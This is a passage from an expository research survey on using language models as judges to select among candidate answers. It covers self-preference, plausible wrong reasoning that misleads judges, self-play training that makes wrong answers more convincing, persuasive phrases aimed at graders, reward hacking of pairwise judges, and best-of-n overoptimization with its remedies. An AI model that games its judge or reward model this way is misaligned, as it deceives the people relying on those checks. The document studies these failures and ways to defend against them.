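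A direct test would give one model's answers both to that model and to an equally capable judge from another family, but the studies above don't isolate this comparison. Stephan and colleagues come closest, since their pairs included two solutions from the same model. Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen models performed very similarly across the different pairs, which suggests that models don't do much worse when judging their own answers. But those averages include many easy pairs in which both solutions were correct, so they could hide a difference on hard questions.

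Such a difference can matter even when two judges have the same average accuracy. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are easy for the model that writes the answers and one-third are hard. When that model judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 45% on hard ones. A judge from another family is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, so both judges average 75%.

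On an easy question where each of eight candidates has a 75% chance of being correct, a knockout returns a correct answer about 99% of the time with the first judge and 97% with the second. On a hard question where only one of the eight is correct, the figures are 9% and 27%. The judge from the other family is the better choice here. A developer can check whether two real judges differ in this way by comparing them on questions with known answers and tallying results separately for the questions that the answering model usually gets wrong.

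When a pool contains answers from several model families, a developer can avoid the authorship bonus by using a judge from a family that wrote none of them. If no such judge is good enough, the developer can measure the chosen judge's bias by comparing its ranking with several outside judges' rankings of the same answers, as Ansari and colleagues do.

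## Why do convincing wrong answers beat correct ones?

A wrong answer can win simply because it looks right, even if it isn't longer, more confident or written by the judge's own model. A judge can test whether a worked solution is plausible by checking that the steps are sensible and that the conclusion follows from them. To test whether it is correct, the judge has to work out the answer itself, or at least redo the steps on which the conclusion depends. That takes about as much work as answering the question, and a judge that can't answer the question may be unable to do it at all.

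Most correct solutions look right, so judging by plausibility often gives the correct verdict, but it fails when a solution reasons soundly from a false step. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked to name the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It reasoned that she was a fan with a connection to the band, double-checked this, and answered Amanda Kessel. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. The reasoning is coherent, so a judge that doesn't know who appears in the video has little reason to reject the answer.

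### What happens when judges see the reasoning

Tu and colleagues asked ten judges to assess one answer at a time, first seeing only the final answer and then its reasoning too. The table shows results for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% were correct. The paper reports the judges' errors as shares of all answers, which are converted here into separate shares of the wrong and the correct answers.

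| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning misled the weaker judges, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to find mistakes. These two also became much stricter with correct answers. Strictness toward all answers does less harm in a tournament, because the same judge compares both candidates and has to pick one.

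Even the strong judges accepted more answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning. Some of those additional answers may have been correct, so the increase alone doesn't show how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to mislead.

In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The final answers stayed the same, so a judge that tested only correctness should have accepted them at the same rate. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start, and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

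### The judge–truth gap

The *judge–truth gap* is the share of answers that a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the accuracy of the answers, f the false-positive rate, and m the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

acceptance rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

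Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a·m

When the Qwen3-8B judge could see the reasoning, it accepted 85.7% of the wrong answers and rejected 4.3% of the correct ones. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but the judge accepted 88%. The gap between those two rates is 0.768 × 0.857 − 0.232 × 0.043, or about 0.65.

Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't fall below 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model answers 20% correctly, the limit is 80 points. The limit is therefore highest on questions that are hard for the model writing the answers, whatever their general difficulty. On difficult competition mathematics, for example, Qwen3-4B answered 63.7% of the problems correctly when it could reason normally, and the gap was only 0.086.

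The formula sets a ceiling and doesn't predict how close to it a judge will come. A strict judge can even have a negative gap, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it saw the reasoning. Nor does a gap of zero make a judge useful for selection, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can cancel out. Selection depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. If separate verdicts decide between a correct and a wrong answer, with a coin toss when both verdicts are the same, the correct answer wins with probability

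½ + ½[(1 − m) − f]

### Training a model to convince its judge

The formula comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which is separate from the paper by Zhou, Huang and colleagues on rewriting experiments. It describes what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts, called self-play. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the main model was Qwen3-4B.

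In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to make the accepted ones more likely. After two rounds, the model answered 1,319 test questions, and a program compared its final answers with an answer key withheld from both the model and the judge.

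Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's built-in reasoning and asking for a short, structured answer. When it can work through the problems at length, the same model solves about 93% of them.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between them reached 0.735, close to its ceiling of about 0.79. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed around 0.9 and accuracy didn't clearly improve.

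Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The same model also did the judging, so training could have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge read answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model, while the number of wrong answers hardly changed.

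Length doesn't explain this result, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. They had a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. The training method wasn't the cause either. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

The gap was much smaller where accuracy was high, as the formula implies. The models in this table judged their own answers.

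| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling for the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, a variant of GSM8K, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

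A repeat with Gemma-3-12B gave less clear results. Acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in only three of five runs. Answers also became longer in those three runs, so a preference for length may have contributed.

The main experiment shows what training against a pointwise judge can do when the model can't reason properly. A tournament doesn't train the model and can only choose among answers the model already writes, so such convincing errors should be rarer. However, Zhou also found a widening gap without training when a pointwise judge selected programs by best-of-n.

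Such answers could make a tournament little better than a random pick. Before training, the 4B judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If the judge's separate verdicts on the two answers decided each match, a correct answer would beat a wrong one 66% of the time, and a lone correct answer among eight would win a knockout 28% of the time. After training, the judge accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones. The correct answer would then win 53% of its matches and 15% of knockouts, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. A judge that reads both answers together might do better.

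### What a rival answer can expose

The argument for comparing answers is that a judge is more likely to notice a convincing mistake, such as the omitted factor of seven in Guan and Du's counting problem, next to an answer that avoids it. The judge only has to check the step where the two solutions differ, rather than every line.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also argues that a rival answer gives the judge a more reliable reference point than its own poorly calibrated scale, but the tests behind this claim measure consistency, not correctness.

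Comparing answers may also remove part of the effect of plausible reasoning. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges the same answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. A plain explanation raised the average acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3% for wrong answers, and from 76.7% to 87.4% for correct ones. The judges lowered their standard for both kinds of answer, but on average they told them apart about as well as they did without explanations.

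In a tournament, all the candidates usually come with reasoning, so any boost they share cancels out in each match, but one candidate's reasoning may still be more convincing than the other's. The average also hides differences between judges. About half became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw explanations, and the rest became worse.

Plain explanations had about the same effect on the judges as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, and the more rhetorical arguments misled the judges no more than the others did. Generic text that didn't support the particular answer made the judges slightly less likely to accept that answer. A filter for flattery or emotional appeals would therefore miss most of the problem.

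Comparing two answers reveals a mistake only if they don't share it. When each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, 64% of random pairs contain two wrong answers and only 32% contain one correct and one wrong. Pairs of wrong answers were the hardest for the judges that Stephan and colleagues tested, even though these judges could reply that neither answer was correct. When both answers were correct, the best judges recognized this more than 95% of the time.

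Finding the mistake may not be enough either, as Jeong and colleagues' sample of wrong verdicts showed.

Comparing answers in pairs doesn't prevent reward hacking in training either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a Qwen3-8B judge that reasoned about pairs of answers before choosing. The trained model scored well on a benchmark of open-ended requests because it had learned to write answers that exploit judges. The same happened when the training judge scored answers one at a time. Training searches far more widely for a judge's weaknesses than sampling a few answers does, so the result is a warning about strong selection and doesn't measure the risk in a small tournament.

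### How often the correct answer loses

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest available test of the matches that decide a tournament. It sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The resulting 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and each contains one correct answer and one with a subtle mistake. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely much on style to tell them apart.

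Many strong judges of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing, partly because the scoring counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers. The questions were also ones that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. Tan and colleagues expected a model that struggles to answer a question correctly to also struggle to compare answers to that question.

Better prompts have since raised these scores. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 350 pairs. With a plain prompt, the model chose the correct answer 64.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when the model first had to explain the topic as if to a beginner and look for gaps in its explanation. Taking the majority of ten such verdicts raised accuracy to 77.7%, and having the model criticize all ten before making a final choice raised it to 78.6%.

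In a knockout tournament among eight answers, one of them correct, these rates would raise the chance of selecting the correct answer from 27% to 49%. Most of the gain came from better reasoning in each verdict. Repetition added less, and on some pairs all ten verdicts contained the same mistake.

Stephan and colleagues tested older judges, which did about as well on worked solutions to mathematics problems. When exactly one of two solutions was correct, Llama 3.1 70B identified it in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Qwen2.5 14B in 69% to 80%. Most of those pairs came from two different models, so the judges' preference for the stronger model affected these figures too.

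None of these tests varies how convincing the wrong answer is while keeping its mistake fixed. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by adding phrases to solutions, such as claims that most people agree with them or that they match the judge's past decisions. When judges scored wrong solutions one at a time, these phrases often raised the scores by a few percent, even with larger judges.

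The study includes a small pairwise test in which Qwen2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders. Adding an appeal to the judge's past decisions to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all the new wins had been ties. The test shows that persuasive phrases affect close calls, but it doesn't measure how often they make a wrong solution beat a correct one, because not every pair contained one of each. Answers sampled in the ordinary way also seldom contain such phrases.

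### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer, with the candidate still in view, before comparing the two. The judge accepts the candidate only if the answers match. The table shows how Qwen3-4B judged wrong answers from the trained model on a subset of 128 test questions.

| Instruction to the judge | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer | 0.89 |
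| Solve the problem, then score the answer and reject it if uncertain | 0.719 |
| Write down your own answer first, and accept only a match | 0.012 |

The subset is small, so the last figure amounts to about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. When the judge first solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the candidates, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. A Llama 3.1 8B judge also improved, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers after committing to its own answer first.

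The reason is simple if the judge really works independently. It can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake and arrives at the same result, which can't happen more often than it gets the question wrong. The false-positive rate is therefore at most

1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling on the rate was 0.07. When told to solve and then score, the judge had a rate ten times as high. Zhou takes this as evidence that the answer the judge was shown influenced its own.

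Other results suggest that asking for reasoning isn't enough. When Hwang and colleagues told Qwen2.5 14B to reason before scoring, the persuasive phrases tended to have more effect, because the judge often repeated them in its justification. Cai and colleagues had ten judges answer the question about the image before giving a verdict, but this raised the rejection rate for persuasively argued wrong answers by only 13% in relative terms. These judges answered just 52% of the main questions correctly on average, so many had no reliable answer to compare with. A judge may also be free to ignore its own answer when giving a verdict, which Zhou's matching rule prevents.

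Part of Zhou's improvement may have come from letting the judge reason at greater length. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while in the repeat with Gemma, the judge that solved the problems first could write 2,048 and had its built-in reasoning switched on. A comparison with equal limits would show how much of the benefit comes from committing to an answer.

The method requires that the judge can solve the task and that either a program or the judge can tell whether two answers match. In Zhou's programming experiment, committing to a solution first helped larger judges but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The second requirement excludes essays, advice and most proofs.

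If the judge solves 93% of the problems and the candidates are right only 20% of the time, the user would do better to take the judge's own answer than to have it pick a candidate. The difference is smaller in an ordinary tournament, where the model that generates the candidates can reason too. The judge's answer then adds roughly as much as one more candidate. Stephan and colleagues found that a majority vote over two candidates and the judge's own answer did at least as well on average as letting the judge choose between the two.

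### Committing to an answer in a pairwise comparison

Some pairwise judges already write their own answer. One JudgeBench prompt, taken from the Arena-Hard benchmark, tells the judge to write a reference answer before analyzing the two candidates. The permutation-consensus method does something similar when the order of presentation changes the verdict. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) added a reference-verification step after its judging system remained weak on JudgeBench with Qwen3-8B. Zhou isolated the effect of committing to an answer first when judging single answers, but none of these works does so for pairs.

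A stricter version would let the judge's own answer decide the match. If it agrees with exactly one candidate, that candidate wins. If it agrees with both or neither, the judge compares them in the usual way. Suppose that in a match between a correct and a wrong candidate, the judge's own answer is correct with probability s and the same as the wrong candidate's with probability w. If an ordinary comparison is right with probability p, the correct candidate wins with probability

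s + (1 − s − w)p

The table assumes a judge that convincing mistakes have misled badly enough to bring p down to 40%.

| Judge's own answer is correct (s) | Judge gives the same wrong answer (w) | Correct candidate wins, ordinary comparison | Correct candidate wins, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 78% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 36% |

Committing to an answer first can help even if the judge usually gets the question wrong. It helps whenever s/(s + w) is greater than p, meaning that when the judge's answer agrees with just one of the two candidates, that candidate is correct more often than the winner of an ordinary comparison. A weak judge can meet this condition if its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, but not if it tends to make the same mistake as the candidates. This is another reason to consider a judge from a different model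 family.

Solving the question once and using that answer in every match works better than solving it anew each time. With the figures in the first row, a lone correct answer among eight would win a knockout 47% of the time if the judge solved the question separately for each match. If the judge solved it once, the correct answer would win at least 70% of the time, because one correct solution would be enough to win all three rounds. But the judge's own answer is also right 70% of the time, so the tournament adds almost nothing to accuracy. It could still select the clearest explanation among the candidates that match the judge's answer.

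Comparison helps more when whole answers can't be matched against each other but the judge can find where they disagree. One model call could read both solutions and write down the question on which they differ, without answering it. A second call, shown neither solution, would answer that question, and its answer would decide the match. For Guan and Du's problem, the question would be how many arrangements come from each one that has the 7 fixed in place, when rotations count as different. The answer is seven, which favors the correct solution.

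This would combine the advantage of a rival answer with an independent check, but would require an extra call or two per match. It could fail if the first call builds one side's assumption into the question, or if the two solutions take such different routes that they have no single point of disagreement. For programs, the judge could write tests before reading either candidate and then run both candidates on them, though a judge that misunderstands the task would write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Zhou suggests tests and scoring criteria fixed in advance as possible extensions to open-ended answers, but has not tried them.

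## What should happen as the pool of answers grows?

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge strongly favors. Simple models show which effect is stronger and at what pool size.

As the pool grows, the winner can become more overrated without becoming worse. If the judge responds to quality plus bias, q + b, the highest total in the pool can rise but not fall as candidates join. If the winner's quality rises more slowly than this total, the winner is more overrated than before, but it may still be a better answer.

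### Deceptive answers that always win

Suppose that 30% of a model's samples are correct and 2% are *deceptive*, meaning wrong but always preferred to a correct answer. The other 68% are poor and lose to both. A correct answer wins if the pool contains no deceptive answer and at least one correct one, which happens with probability

0.98^n − 0.68^n

This probability is 30% for a single sample. It peaks at about 81% with eight candidates, then falls to 52% with 32 and 13% with 100. From 60 candidates on, the user would do better with the model's first answer. The chance of a deceptive winner keeps rising, from 2% with one sample to 15% with eight and 87% with 100.

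The judge in this example would pick the correct answer 97% of the time in a test on random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, because only a small share of incorrect answers are deceptive. But a large pool is likely to contain at least one deceptive answer.

If only 0.2% of samples were deceptive, the peak would move to about 15 candidates and rise to 97%. Success would also fall more slowly, to 82% with 100 candidates.

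The best pool size also depends on the question. On a harder question, where 3% of samples are correct and 2% are deceptive, success peaks at 33% with 30 candidates, compared with 19% with eight. On the easier question, a pool of 30 would lower success from 81% to 55%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version for any scorer. Sort the possible answers into bins by score, let R_b be the share of samples in bin b or below, and let π_b be the share of answers in bin b that are correct. If the selector returns the top-scoring candidate and breaks ties at random, then

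P(correct winner) = Σ_b (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) × π_b

As the pool grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers in the highest bin. That share is zero in the example above. If 1% of all samples were instead correct answers clear enough to tie with the deceptive ones, a third of the highest bin would be correct, and the success rate would level off at 33%. The formula uses only the order of the answers, so it also applies to a tournament whose judge follows one fixed ranking.

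### A noisy judge in a knockout

Real judges sometimes change their verdicts, which slows the rise of deceptive answers. The round-by-round formula behind Chen and colleagues' guarantee for correct answers applies equally to deceptive ones. Let w be the chance that a deceptive answer beats any other kind. While deceptive answers are rare, they rarely meet each other, so each round multiplies their share by about 2w. A tournament with n candidates has log₂ n rounds, so it multiplies the share by about (2w) to the power of log₂ n. If 2% of candidates are deceptive and w = 0.8, deceptive answers win about 8% of tournaments with eight candidates and 34% with 64. The second figure is somewhat too high because deceptive answers do meet each other in later rounds, and the exact formula gives 28%.

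The table compares the two judges on the easier question. The noisy judge also picks a correct answer over a poor one 80% of the time.

| Pool size | Correct winner, consistent judge | Correct winner, noisy judge | Deceptive winner, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| 8 | 81% | 66% | 8% |
| 16 | 72% | 74% | 12% |
| 32 | 52% | 74% | 19% |
| 64 | 27% | 69% | 28% |
| 128 | 8% | 59% | 40% |

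The noisy judge does worse in small pools and better in large ones. Its best pool is about four times as large as the other judge's, and success falls only gradually after that. Deciding each match by a majority of five calls would remove much of this protection, raising w from 0.8 to 0.94 and the share of 64-candidate tournaments won by a deceptive answer from 28% to 58%.

### When an overrated winner is still better

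Both examples assume a class of wrong answers that the judge prefers to correct ones. Now suppose instead that quality q and bias b are independent normal variables with equal spread. The judge still picks the answer with the highest q + b.

On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical answer then comes from quality and half from bias. With eight candidates, the winner's quality and bias are each 1.0 standard deviation above average. Both rise to 1.7 with 64 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000, so the winner becomes both better and more overrated as the pool grows. A perfect judge would pick winners with a quality of 1.4, 2.3 and 3.2 at these sizes, so the bias lowers the winner's quality but doesn't make adding candidates harmful.

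Even with a very biased judge, a larger pool produces a better winner on average. If the standard deviation of the bias b is three times that of the quality q, the winner's quality averages 0.45 standard deviations above the mean with eight candidates and 0.74 with 64.

The assumption that quality and bias are unrelated is more important. If the features the judge favors occur mostly in bad answers, the total q + b can be negatively correlated with quality, for instance when the standard deviation of b is twice that of q and their correlation is −0.6. The winner's average quality then falls with each candidate added after the first. With jointly normal variables, average quality either rises throughout or falls throughout. A rise followed by a fall means that the judge's ranking is informative for most answers but misleading near the top.

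### Why rare, extreme bias matters

Whether the decline happens can depend on how common extreme biases are. A normal distribution has a *light tail*, meaning that values far from the average are extremely rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose an answer's quality and bias add up to 6, and quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If bias has the same distribution, a quality of 3 and a bias of 3 are about 8,000 times as likely as a quality of 0 and a bias of 6, so a very high total is good evidence of high quality. If bias instead has a heavy tail, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x for x above 1, a quality of 0 and a bias of 6 are about 11 times as likely as 3 and 3. The answer is then probably of ordinary quality with a very large bias.

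In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both results in the limit. They assume that quality and error are independent, and consider only answers for which the sum of the two exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of these answers returns to the average of all samples if the error has a heavy enough tail and quality a lighter one. Average quality rises without limit if the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit.

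A larger pool has much the same effect as a higher threshold, because the winner's total rises as the pool grows. With heavy-tailed bias, the tournament would first improve on a random pick and then gradually lose its advantage. Extreme bias is equally common among good and bad answers in this model, so the tournament would not end up worse than a random pick, whereas with deceptive answers it does.

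Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, but the models are now old, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

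Even with light tails, selection can also favor wrong answers if their scores vary more than those of correct ones, as Yano and colleagues found for reward models. Suppose half of all samples are correct, correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score | Correct answers at this score | Pool size at which one answer typically exceeds it |
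|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 8 |
| 3 | 60% | 40 |
| 4 | 37% | 400 |
| 5 | 12% | 4,000 |

A developer who tested pools of up to about 40 answers would see little sign of trouble here.

### When an imperfect judge has a best pool size

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a model in which the answers are numbers. A trained predictor produces k answers, and a judge gives higher scores to answers closer to its own estimate of the right number. The error is the squared distance between the selected answer and the true number.

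Suppose the truth is 1, the guesses are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge prefers numbers close to 3. One guess has an average squared error of 2. If the judge always selects the guess closest to 3, five guesses reduce the error to about 0.5, because the highest of five is usually somewhere near 1. With 64 guesses, the error rises back to about 2, and in huge pools it approaches 4. The judge's preference for higher numbers helps only while the pool contains few guesses above 1, because with more of them the judge selects guesses that are too high.

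Halder and Pehlevan prove that more samples always help if the judge is close enough to the truth, but that there can be a finite best number of samples if the judge is far enough from it. The stricter the selection, the more accurate the judge must be for larger pools to keep helping. If the judge's number is exactly right and the closest guess always wins, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of samples.

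In slides for the 2026 conference version, Halder and Pehlevan give a rule for general scores and losses. Mild selection helps when answers with higher scores tend to have lower losses. Stronger selection can make results worse if answers with high losses tend to have scores far from the average in either direction, because some of them will then have very high scores.

Halder and Pehlevan tested the theory on grade-school mathematics problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing solutions and Mistral-7B scoring them one at a time. With this scorer, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With a much better scorer, the error fell almost steadily, though far more slowly than 1/k². They treat these results as qualitative support and leave a careful analysis of heavy tails for later work.

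Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular distribution. They compare best-of-n with an ideal way of choosing good answers. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and once the pool is large enough, the loss in quality is at most a constant times

(C/n) × log(1/ε) + ε√n

C measures how rare good answers are. If they make up 5% of the model's output, C is 20. The reward model's typical error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error. As the pool grows, the C term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, while the ε term grows because the selected answer is more likely to be one the reward model overrates.

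The square root arises because a small average error can include large errors on a few answers. A reward model with ε = 0.1 could be off by 0.1 on every answer, or perfect on 99% of answers and off by 1 on the rest. A pool of 100 answers will probably include at least one with the larger error. In general, the error on one answer in n can be as large as ε√n without changing the average squared error.

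Apart from the logarithm, the pool size that minimizes this limit grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the typical error raises that pool size by only about 59%. Huang and colleagues prove that quality does decline this way in some cases, but the formula is a worst-case limit and doesn't predict the best size for a particular judge. They also point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for a single question.

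### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples, but the developer needs to know how many. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, average quality has at most one turning point as the pool grows. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to check larger pools for a higher one.

Their method, HedgeTune, estimates the best size from a sample of answers with both judge scores and true quality labels. It replaces each score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

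∫ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from 0 to 1

A larger n puts more weight on the highest percentiles. Once the developer has estimated r(u), the integral gives the expected result for any pool size without a separate run for each. For the deceptive answers in the earlier example, r(u) is 1 between 0.68 and 0.98 and 0 elsewhere, so the integral equals 0.98^n − 0.68^n.

Estimating where the decline begins requires enough labeled answers near the top. If 2% of answers are deceptive, a sample of 100 contains only about two of them, so the estimate would be very rough. One estimate also doesn't suit every question, as the harder question above shows.

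### Softer selection

A developer can also keep a large pool without always returning its top answer. *Soft best-of-n* draws the winner at random, with probability proportional to exp(λS), where S is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring one.

If the poor answers in the first example score 0, the correct ones 0.8 and the deceptive ones 1, the strict maximum almost never returns a correct answer from a very large pool. Soft selection returns one 48% of the time with λ = 1, 82% with λ = 5, and 22% with λ = 20. At the best setting, selection depends heavily on the large score difference between poor and correct answers but only weakly on the small one between correct and deceptive answers.

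Khalaf and colleagues tested this by making a reward model misleading only for its highest-scoring answers. Even when this affected just the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring answer, starting at roughly 50 candidates. They used true quality labels to help find λ. When the reward model was always wrong, the best setting was λ = 0, which picks an answer at random.

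Choosing λ is harder when a judge can err in several ways. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates for robot-control models. No single setting was best on both metrics under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

Another option is to accept every candidate above some standard and return one of them at random. Iyengar proves that the success rate then never falls as the pool grows. It levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the example, if the judge accepts both correct and deceptive answers, the success rate levels off at 94%, while the strict maximum reaches 81% at best.

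The best selection rule varies between real scorers. On competition mathematics, Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers was right for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for choosing randomly among accepted answers. On graduate-level science questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for accepting answers after a single judge call.

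### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods give less credit to high scores that might be wrong. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism does this by limiting how much selection can favor any one answer. It gives each answer the weight

max(0, (S − t)/β)

and sets the threshold t so that the weights average 1. An answer's weight says how many times as likely it becomes compared with ordinary sampling. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than about 11 times as likely, however large the pool. In the example, t is 0.5, and the method returns a correct answer 90% of the time and a deceptive one 10% of the time.

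Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method that doesn't weaken as the pool grows. Quality can still fall from a temporary peak, but not below the guaranteed level.

The same limit applies to rare correct answers. If 2% of samples are correct and score 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 candidates returns a correct answer 73% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.1 would return one only about 22% of the time, even from a huge pool. A developer who draws large pools to find rare solutions would lose much of the benefit.

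*From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the score of each unusual answer. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and the penalty is proportional to the network's error. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it fell only from 82.6% to 81.1%.

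The penalty alone worked almost as well as the penalty combined with the reward model, scoring 80.3% with 512 candidates. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers, which has the same weakness as a majority vote.

### What a tournament would need

All of these remedies were designed for numerical scores. Stopping earlier is the easiest to transfer to tournaments, because HedgeTune uses only percentiles. A developer could rank labeled pools with round-robins and estimate how often the answers at each rank are correct. In a knockout, noise also affects the result, so measuring success directly at several pool sizes is safer.

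Soft selection requires a score for every candidate. A round-robin can provide these scores, unlike a knockout, but it takes many more comparisons. The developer could then use Bradley–Terry scores in place of S. At λ = 1, the ratio of two candidates' chances of being selected would equal the odds that the judge prefers the first to the second. If a candidate wins every match, its best-fitting score is infinite, so the fit needs repeated comparisons or an assumption that keeps scores moderate.

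Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed zero point. The same score can mean a good answer in one pool and a bad one in another, so a tournament has no obvious standard for accepting candidates. Comparing every candidate with the same few reference answers of known quality would provide a standard for that question.

A pessimistic tournament would need a sign that the judge may be wrong about a candidate, such as a measure of how unusual the answer is. Variation in the candidate's match results isn't enough, because a deceptive answer that wins every match shows no variation and so looks completely reliable.

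When it's possible to check whether final answers are the same, a knockout could also stop early and let the survivors vote. With the noisy judge from the table and 64 candidates, playing to the end returns a correct answer 69% of the time. After three rounds, eight candidates remain, each with a 66% chance of being correct. In 91% of tournaments, at least four of the eight are correct, and the correct answer then wins the vote unless exactly four are correct and the other four share one wrong answer. But on the harder question, fewer than one of the eight survivors would be correct on average, so a vote would rarely find the right answer.

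## What has happened in experiments with larger pools?

In theory, a larger pool can keep improving the selected answer, stop helping, or make it worse, depending on how often the model writes answers that the judge overrates. The clearest experimental example of failure comes from Zhou, who followed up the self-play experiment by testing best-of-n selection without training.

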